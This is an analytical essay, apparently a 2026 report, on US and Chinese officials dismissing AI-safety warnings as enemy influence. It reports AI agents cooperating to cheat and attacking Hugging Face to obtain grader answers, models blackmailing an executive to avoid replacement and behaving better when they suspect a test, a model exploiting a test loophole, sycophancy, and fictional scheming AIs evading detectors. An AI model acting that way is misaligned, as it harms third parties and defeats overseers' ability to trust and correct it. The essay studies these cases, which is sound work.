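On 14 September 2026, two days after the head of a leading American AI company asked the industry to slow down, President Trump wrote that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. The same day, Chinese officials and state media attacked the proposal as an American plan to hold China back.

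### Two earlier accusations

In 2024 the suspected foreign sponsor was Britain. On 21 November, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI risks. In his letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz argued that the Centre had to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. It had commented on federal AI policies and spoken at a Senate forum, and its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. That week it was also hosting a San Francisco conference with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

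Cruz's legal question was reasonable, since someone who lobbies in Washington on a British nonprofit's instructions may have to register. But the press release about the letter, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, also said that Europeans were "seeking to hamstring US AI development". As evidence of a link to the British government, Cruz cited the Centre's research collaborations and the joint conference, but no payment or instruction. The conference was publicly announced in a British press release, which Cruz cited in his footnotes.

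Cruz also warned that copying foreign rules would put the United States behind China. In his account, Britain was promoting the warnings and China would benefit from them. China could benefit wherever the rules came from.

By April 2026 the suspicion had moved to China itself. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to his panel on the existential threat of AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". The Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* published this reply before the panel met, so Bessent was objecting to who the speakers were rather than to anything they said on it.

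### The warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

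Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligent systems. The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His statement about the missing plan is more credible, because he was in a position to know and it did not flatter his employer.

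On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and since about that summer progress had become so fast that it might outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was his alarm at a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them.

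The incident caused little economic damage. But Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Others could investigate the incident, as the evaluation organisation METR had done, but could not yet test the forecast.

Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he wrote, AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so they would not have known what to do with the extra time. By 2026 he thought that even a year or two of additional safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

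1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

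In the essay's section on China, Amodei urged Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's better model. He believed these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

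These demands make sense together from an American point of view. If China falls further behind, American companies can spend more time on safety without losing their lead. The combination is much less attractive to China, because the United States would first cut off China's chip supply and then ask it to agree to a common pace.

Two of Amodei's main competitors quickly supported him. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" within hours, although Siegel notes that Musk also called Coxon's resignation post a psy-op. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would take similar steps.

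### Beijing's "Cold War playbook"

The *Global Times*, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, responded on 14 September with an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to the Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial argued that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety, but that its true agenda was to curb China's AI development, preserve American dominance and keep China out of the global governance of AI.

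The editorial accused Amodei of using the danger of AI as an argument for excluding China. It argued for including China, warning that exclusion would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", which was close to Amodei's own concern.

According to Stan, China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would hamper global governance. A *Global Times* report of 18 September (*GT Economic Investigates*, 2026) shows that Guo had been asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, so "fear-mongering" referred at least partly to fear of China rather than fear of AI.

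Chinese commentators had begun to describe American safety policy as containment before the essay appeared. On 30 August an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV argued that American efforts to restrain "dangerous capabilities" in other countries would not seem sincere until American companies faced real scrutiny at home. Siegel also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who said that Chinese state media had similarly implied that the United States wanted to set the terms on which everyone else could use AI while leaving its own companies unregulated.

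Amodei's plan partly answered this objection, since its first two steps would put American companies under scrutiny. But only Anthropic had committed to the first step, and the American government had agreed to neither step.

The *Global Times* investigation of 18 September focused on money. It reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and that the essay had appeared the day after these plans became known. Anthropic had also agreed to buy large amounts of computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else.

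### Trump's "sick conspiracy"

Trump first responded that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. On the evening of 14 September he published several angrier posts, which Edelson (2026) quotes in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*. In one, he wrote of a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers", added that "the only one that is happy about it is China", and ended with a warning to conspiracy theorists, traitors and leakers. In another, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

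Trump did not say who had organised the conspiracy. In a further post, he said AI was being attacked because the United States was leading every other country. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, reads this as blaming an unnamed foreign country. That is a natural reading, but Trump could also have meant that Americans were attacking their own country's success.

He also treated two sets of critics as one, writing that people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood were revolutionaries for an evil cause. Amodei belonged to the first set but could hardly have belonged to the second, since his company was buying huge amounts of computing power.

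### Which charges they made

Both governments made a benefit claim, and both suggested more than that. The table sorts the main statements by type of charge.

| Charge | Chinese officials and state media | Trump and his advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | American executives exaggerate the danger to protect their lead | Somebody manufactured the alarm, but not clearly China |
| Sponsorship | The essay is evidence of US government policy | Suggested by the word "traitors", with no sponsor named |
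| Amplification | None in these statements | None about the essay |
| Benefit | The United States and Anthropic gain | China gains |

The Chinese claim about who would benefit was correct about the section on chips, since Amodei openly wrote that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Some American critics agreed. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), the journalist Alex Shultz accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War, but judged him better than his rivals on safety and regulation.

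The timing of the share sale and the purchases of computing power don't show that safety was a pretext. A company using fear as advertising might act this way, but so might one that believes the danger is real and thinks it cannot slow down alone, which was the attitude Coxon had complained about. A better test is whether the plan would restrain Anthropic as well as its competitors, and at least on paper it would. Liu Dian of Fudan University objected in the *Global Times* that large companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than small ones, so even rules that bind everyone may favour the leaders. That is a good reason to examine the rules closely, but it isn't evidence about whether AI agents attacked systems without permission.

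The commerce ministry's case was weaker when it treated a company chief's essay as government policy. American officials shared Amodei's wish to restrict China's access to chips. But the president attacked him by name on the same day as the ministry did, so the call for a slowdown was not American government policy.

Trump was also partly right that a slowdown would benefit China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China would have more time to catch up. Amodei had told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. His first two steps would not bind China, and the third might never happen. But the essay proposed chip controls to keep China behind in the meantime, and Trump did not take this into account in his posts.

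How much China would gain from a slowdown depends on the size of the American lead. Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot", whereas Bessent said a few weeks later that Chinese models could be 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones. A larger lead would give American companies more time to work on safety before China caught up, so Trump's claim weakened his own objection.

The claim that China was happy about the "conspiracy" is harder to defend, at least where the essay is concerned, because two Chinese ministries and a leading state newspaper had just condemned it. The condemnation may have been insincere, but China had an obvious reason to be angry about losing access to chips. A secret Chinese role is unlikely for the same reason, since an influence operation run from Beijing would hardly have produced a widely read demand to tighten export controls on China. Chinese state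 media had shown more enthusiasm for American complaints about data centres, though fake accounts promoting those complaints had found almost no audience.

Beijing objected to Amodei's essay as an American's attempt to stop China from catching up, and Trump as a call for his own side to slow down. Sheehan observes that each country knows its own debate contains conflicting views but tends to see a grand conspiracy in the other's. Robert Jervis described the same tendency in 1968.

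### Does China have no "doomers"?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on 13 September that China had no "doomer" groups pushing for a pause in AI development. Siegel reports that Sacks considered this a primary sign of a manufactured campaign. Sacks seems to have reasoned that if fear of AI were a natural response to the technology, Chinese people would be organising too.

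Sacks had earlier blamed American donors, and that accusation did not depend on Chinese involvement. In November 2025 he described a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Fortune (2025) reported, supposedly backed by rich donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and includes many people who worry about AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and argues that much of their money comes from a small circle.

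China has people and institutions that work on the dangers Amodei described, including Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In 2023 Zeng signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. In March 2024 he and Xue Lan joined Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in stating that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Self-improvement was also the first of the two dangers in Amodei's essay.

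Sacks could fairly reply that these scholars work in officially approved institutions, and that none of them leads a public campaign to make China stop. That narrower claim is probably right, but it is weak evidence against the American groups. The Chinese government tightly restricts all independent political campaigning, so we would expect few such groups in China whether the American ones were sincere or manufactured. The likelihood ratio described earlier is therefore close to 1.

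The Chinese scholars' work also doesn't guarantee that Beijing would slow its own companies. A government can fund research into AI's dangers and still develop AI quickly. To find out whether China would accept limits, Washington would have to ask for them and check whether China kept to them.

The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted Sacks, one of Trump's own advisers, in its investigation of 18 September. It repeated his demand that executives "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic". The quotation is not evidence that Beijing wrote his criticism, and the same applies when Chinese state media quote people who warn about AI.

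### The notice about foreign agents

About 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, the Justice Department issued a notice to "citizens and noncitizens". According to Klippenstein, it warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in any public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk arrest and prosecution. The notice did not name any specific protest, but Klippenstein thinks the target is easy to guess from the timing. Three days later, Trump threatened to use the criminal and civil justice system against "bad" actors in AI. But the notice is not evidence that the department had found a foreign agent among AI's critics.

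The wording Klippenstein quotes is also broader than FARA, which requires some relationship with a foreign principal. Almost any protest against a national policy could be said to further some foreign power's goals. An official who left out the relationship requirement would be treating the claim that a protest helps a foreign power as grounds for prosecution.

Even if prosecutors never used a notice like this, it could affect people's willingness to protest, as negative labels did in the Chinese survey experiment. American courts are far more independent than Chinese ones, but few people can afford to defend themselves against a federal charge.

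### What the two governments did next

While Trump was describing a conspiracy that pleased China, his officials were preparing to discuss AI's dangers with Beijing. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the aim was to flag incidents that threatened national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

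Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, also discussed rogue AI agents and the risk that terrorists or other non-state groups would use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Five months earlier, Bessent had mocked Senator Sanders for seeking Chinese views on AI. Negotiating for one's country is different from inviting foreign advice, but Bessent was now treating the danger as real enough to discuss with a rival.

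Xi Jinping then visited Washington for a three-day summit. On 26 September the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts described AI as a risk the two countries share but cautioned that competition still loomed.

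Neither government agreed to slow down. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). At about the same time, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He apparently would accept an emergency channel but saw a broader safety agreement as a concession.

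In early October, Bessent similarly complained of "alarmism without solutions." When an interviewer asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (*Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, Stan, 2026). He did not address the problem Coxon and Amodei had both described, that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Yet he also said the United States could not lose its lead to the Chinese, so he applied this reasoning to countries but not to companies. The same article says the United States still planned to propose the warning system, which suggests the two governments had not yet settled how their new channel would work.

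In November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He praised the White House for the incident channel and noted that its accord with the companies encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and he proposed a law with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still supported both export controls and coordination with China, a combination Chinese commentators had called contradictory.

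On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Amodei had asked for such measures in September, but this doesn't show that he caused them, since Washington had its own reasons and a scandal over the chip company Nvidia had added to the pressure. The administration had moved towards the chip restrictions in his essay, despite Beijing's opposition to them, but had still not accepted the slowdown, which Trump opposed.

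Trump and Xi met again three days later in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

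## What makes warnings about misaligned AI easy or hard to dismiss as enemy work?

People who warn about misaligned AI can point to misbehaviour that others have examined, but their most serious warning is about systems more capable than today's. A listener who suspects enemy manipulation can therefore accept the evidence and still ask why the people giving the warning draw such frightening conclusions from it.

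### What AI systems have already done

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board to help one another cheat. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to get the answers to their task. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

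Experts disagree about what to call the Hugging Face attack. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says "It's not gone rogue," because the AI had done what it was asked, though by cheating. One of the three investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both can be right, because a system can be misaligned without rebelling, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that journalists uncritically accepted the industry's account of how powerful they were. Weak restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company.

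Researchers have also produced misbehaviour on purpose. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for an invented company, and the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 79 percent.

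### Delay, forecasts and staged tests

People who warn about misaligned AI usually ask for time, which a rival could use to catch up. Opponents of regulation cite this risk even when a proposal involves little delay. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a website, funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

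Warnings are harder to dismiss as enemy work when they call for precautions that cause little delay. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. China would gain very little from this requirement unless the government ordered a shutdown, because the ability alone would barely slow American developers.

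The worst outcome also has no precedent. In the missile example, the minister could estimate the chance of a fault from the record of earlier missiles, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. One official may start from odds of 1 in 10 and another from 1 in 1,000, and neither can prove the other wrong. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. That would work only if someone noticed in time. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company missed this and other chances to discover what was happening.

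Experts disagree too widely to offer much help. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most mental work as well as people) a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". Krishnan was talking about timing, so he could be right even if such a system would be dangerous once it arrived. But a leader looking for an unworried expert can cite him, and one who sees such a wide range of estimates may decide that they are all politically motivated.

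A different doubt about test results is that the researchers caused the behaviour they reported. Anthropic's blackmail test was highly artificial, since its designers left the model few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail. A sceptic can reasonably say that the test shows what a model may do in that situation but not how often it will do so in ordinary use.

The test's artificiality may also have made Claude behave better. In a version that asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it tried blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 7 percent of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, good results are weaker evidence that they will behave well outside one.

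However, people can abuse this argument by taking bad behaviour as proof of misalignment and good behaviour as proof of concealment, which is how James Angleton reasoned about Soviet defectors. Anthropic's researchers avoided this by sorting the runs by what the model had written and comparing the results, which might have shown no difference.

A warning about misalignment is also easier to dismiss when listeners hear it alongside other complaints. Doug Kelly runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta. After Bernie Sanders's panel with two Chinese scientists, Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans from building data centres, and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into it". Chinese operators did post about data centres, but Kelly used those posts to discredit a discussion of human extinction.

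### Donors and motives

The most sustained attacks on AI safety groups have been about money. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant the company was frightening people into supporting rules that would favour it over smaller competitors. A month later he described a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex".

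The donors he had in mind are real and include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and, before his conviction for fraud, the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. The largest funder is Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), the foundation said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI.

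Sacks argued that the donors' money had changed American opinion, citing polls in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology the government promotes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talked about.

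Adelstein's answer was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. By September 2026, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to a *Politico* poll cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The groups these donors fund may have helped spread that fear. But the poll also followed the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which people had reason to find alarming whoever publicised them.

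Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The next day, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that friends of Anthropic backed organisations warning about AI. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

In October, Wang (2026) tried to trace the connections in detail in the *Stanford Review*, a student publication. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* examined *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits had helped organise the letter. A leader of one had been a director at a charity that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation,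 and the other publicly lists its donors.

These records show who helped with the letter, but not that anyone paid 1,300 people at competing companies to sign it or that the signers were wrong about their own work. Wang also notes that Congressman Ted Lieu had accepted donations from Anthropic and that he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the bill's draft was dated 13 July, before the public knew of any attack. Lieu probably had a bill ready and used the incident to promote it, but someone who already believed in a plot could take the date as a sign of foreknowledge.

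The accusers have their own interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts and found that much of the criticism came from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He concludes that the charge of a funded campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. His evidence has a similar weakness to theirs. The attacks increased sharply after Coxon resigned, but people who disliked the warnings would have reacted to that news at the same time without coordinating. Johnston accepts that many AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny. *Transformer*, which has reported critically on the industry's use of China, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

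Almost all the money in this dispute is American, so the accusers need a further argument to present the warnings as enemy work. A Daily Caller News Foundation commentary claims that effective altruists "think we should let China win the AI race" and likens them to people who wanted to disarm during the Cold War. This turns a claim that China would benefit into a claim about what the people giving the warnings want. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* is more careful. It calls the September alarm "an op" but says the concerns deserve attention even if the people raising them have bad motives.

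### What an accuser has to explain

Some of the people accused of helping China have worked to hold it back. *Transformer* reports that officials linked to research on AI risk helped create the American chip controls of October 2022. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan, who had ties to CSET, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*) that he had always worked to ensure that "the United States — not China — leads the world in AI". In his essay, Amodei also called for tighter chip controls. A Chinese influence operation would have had little reason to support people with this record.

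The same record makes their warnings easier to dismiss in Beijing, where officials saw Amodei's essay as an attempt to keep China behind. American ambitions have also made it harder for Chinese people to argue for safety rules. The technology scholar Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her this line made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China.

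The breadth of concern is also hard to explain as enemy work. A foreign government might pay a few organisers, but it could hardly have recruited two thirds of the American public, politicians from both parties and staff at several rival companies. Accusers can reply that the public has been fooled rather than bought. That reply is weaker for employees who can see the systems for themselves, though they could still be mistaken about the future.

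A sceptical government can also repeat some of the experiments. Anthropic published the code for its blackmail tests, and anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and run it on their own computers. The Hugging Face attack is harder to check, because outsiders depend on OpenAI for the agents' records. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

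A misaligned system could harm China as well as the United States, and Chinese developers have begun to find similar problems in their own models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". An American security company reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment. A Chinese government framework published in September 2026 says AI's "self-accelerating trend" could exceed human control. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described.

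But not every AI failure would harm both countries. If an American company's agents break into an American hospital's computers, China loses nothing. Only a very capable system that escaped everyone's control would clearly threaten both, and that part of the warning has the least direct evidence. Chinese leaders may also think they don't face the danger yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks Americans were debating.

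### Four warnings compared

The table compares the warnings about AI with three earlier ones.

| Warning | Who gains if leaders heed it | Can anyone check it in time? | Would a rival share the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941 | The Soviet Union, by being ready; Britain, if alarm led to a German-Soviet war | Partly. Troops and overflights were visible, but Hitler's intentions were not | Germany would not, as the attacker. Britain would, if a Soviet defeat freed German forces |
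| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | The Soviet Union, if it built the bomb first; both countries, if neither built it | Doubts about the design, yes. The danger of an arms race, no | Yes, if the two countries used the bombs in a war |
| Climate change | Countries that avoid the costs of cutting emissions; sellers of clean technology; most people in the long run | Warming, yes. The full damage, only partly | Yes, but unevenly |
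| Misaligned AI | Developers that do not slow down; everyone, if the danger is real | Present misbehaviour, yes. Loss of control over future systems, perhaps not | Local failures, no. Loss of control over a very capable system, yes |

Climate change is the closest match to misaligned AI as a shared harm, but it gives governments decades to compare forecasts with measurements. AI developers are improving their systems within months, so a leader who waits for proof may, like Stalin, get it only when the harm has begun. The hydrogen bomb is a closer match for the fear of falling behind. If the United States had waited to build it, the country could still have relied on its large stock of atomic bombs. It is less clear what would protect a country that fell behind in AI.

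### A warning in wartime

In February 2026 Anthropic would not relax its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon all but blacklisted the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Anthropic was refusing certain uses of its models, not warning that they were misaligned. But a developer is often the first to find a fault in its own system, and officials who saw its last objection as political may see a warning about that fault the same way.

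Suppose the missile minister's country is at war and uses an AI system to direct its air defences. An engineer reports that the system altered its own records in several exercises to hide mistakes, and she wants to switch it off for two weeks to find out why. The minister has more reason than in peacetime to suspect enemy manipulation, because the enemy could defeat his air defences with little effort by persuading him to switch them off. A false warning is more likely, so the engineer's report is weaker evidence of a fault.

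The enemy also has more reason to sabotage the system, perhaps by tampering with the data it learns from. If it did, the minister would be right that the enemy was involved, but the system would still be dangerous, as the engineer warned. Evidence of enemy interference could therefore be a reason to take her warning more seriously.

War also increases the harm done by acting on a warning. Suppose an undetected fault would do 200 units of harm, and switching the system off would prevent that harm. In peacetime the shutdown itself does 5 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2.5 percent. During the war it does 40, because enemy aircraft would get through, so the chance must be above 20 percent. If the minister puts the chance at 15 percent, he should order the shutdown in peacetime but not during the war.

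He could also keep the system running and require officers to confirm its decisions. If this costs 10 and halves the expected loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a fault is above 10 percent, so at 15 percent he should do it. A minister who thinks he must either switch the system off or ignore the engineer will miss this option. Dismissing the warning leaves the possible fault in a system that controls weapons, but it is tempting because it seems to remove the problem.

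### Rivalry in published scenarios

*AI 2027*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a fictional account of how such a decision might go. The group says it depicts "one of many possible futures". In the scenario, the White House concentrates on staying ahead of China, while a much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, which they consider unlikely. China wants an arms control treaty because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

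In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading American company builds Agent-4, a system that secretly works against its makers. The company's researchers find warning signs but no conclusive proof. Their detectors sometimes raise false alarms, so colleagues can argue that all the alarms are false. They can also argue that Agent-4 could do little harm under supervision. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises the leaders' choice as one between slowing down and racing on, when the evidence is speculative and China is only months behind. The scenario has an ending for each choice.

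In this part of the story, China's progress is enough to make the worried researchers' evidence seem too weak to act on, without anyone having to call the researchers Chinese agents. The story plausibly describes how rivalry might raise the standard of proof, but people who already worried about misalignment wrote it, and it cannot show how real officials would behave.

### Could the system itself blame the enemy?

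*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story from the same group, AI Futures Project, describes an AI that does make the accusation. The United States concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and shuts it down, but China has stolen a copy. Chinese researchers ask their own leading model to help interpret the American test results, but it is secretly allied with Agent-4 and steers them towards doubt. Most of the experts remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that the United States condemned Agent-4 because it would not serve American ambitions. Chinese leaders find this easy to believe because they already thought the United States wanted to dominate the world. Agent-4 later gives dozens of other governments the same explanation.

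This is fiction, and there appears to be no documented case of a real AI system defending itself by calling a warning enemy propaganda. There is evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities this would take. In Anthropic's tests, models threatened a person to avoid being replaced. Language models can also change people's beliefs. In a 2024 study by the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That model used facts to argue against conspiracy theories, so the result doesn't show how well a model could persuade experts of a false one.

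An AI system could repeat the accusation without inventing it, since politicians and newspapers in both countries have already published it many times. It might also do so without trying to protect itself. Developers have found that models tend to tell users what they want to hear. If an official who already suspected China asked such a model who was behind a safety warning, it might agree with him just because training had rewarded agreement. It would then be acting like General Golikov, who gave Stalin the reports he wanted, rather than like a double agent.

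Such flattery is much more likely than a secret alliance between AI systems, and it could do harm wherever officials use AI to summarise intelligence or assess foreign propaganda. It would be hardest to notice if the official already held the same view. But people who warn about AI could also misuse this possibility by dismissing every accusation of foreign influence as something a machine might have written. If a suspect system claimed that an enemy had paid the engineer, the claim could still be true, and investigators could look for evidence in her bank records.

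## How can a government check a warning that might also serve an enemy?

Bank records might show that an enemy paid the missile engineer, but not whether the guidance units fail in the cold. The minister therefore needs separate investigations of the engineer's contacts and the missile. If the fault is real, he also needs a precaution that gives the enemy as little advantage as possible.

### Two teams for two questions

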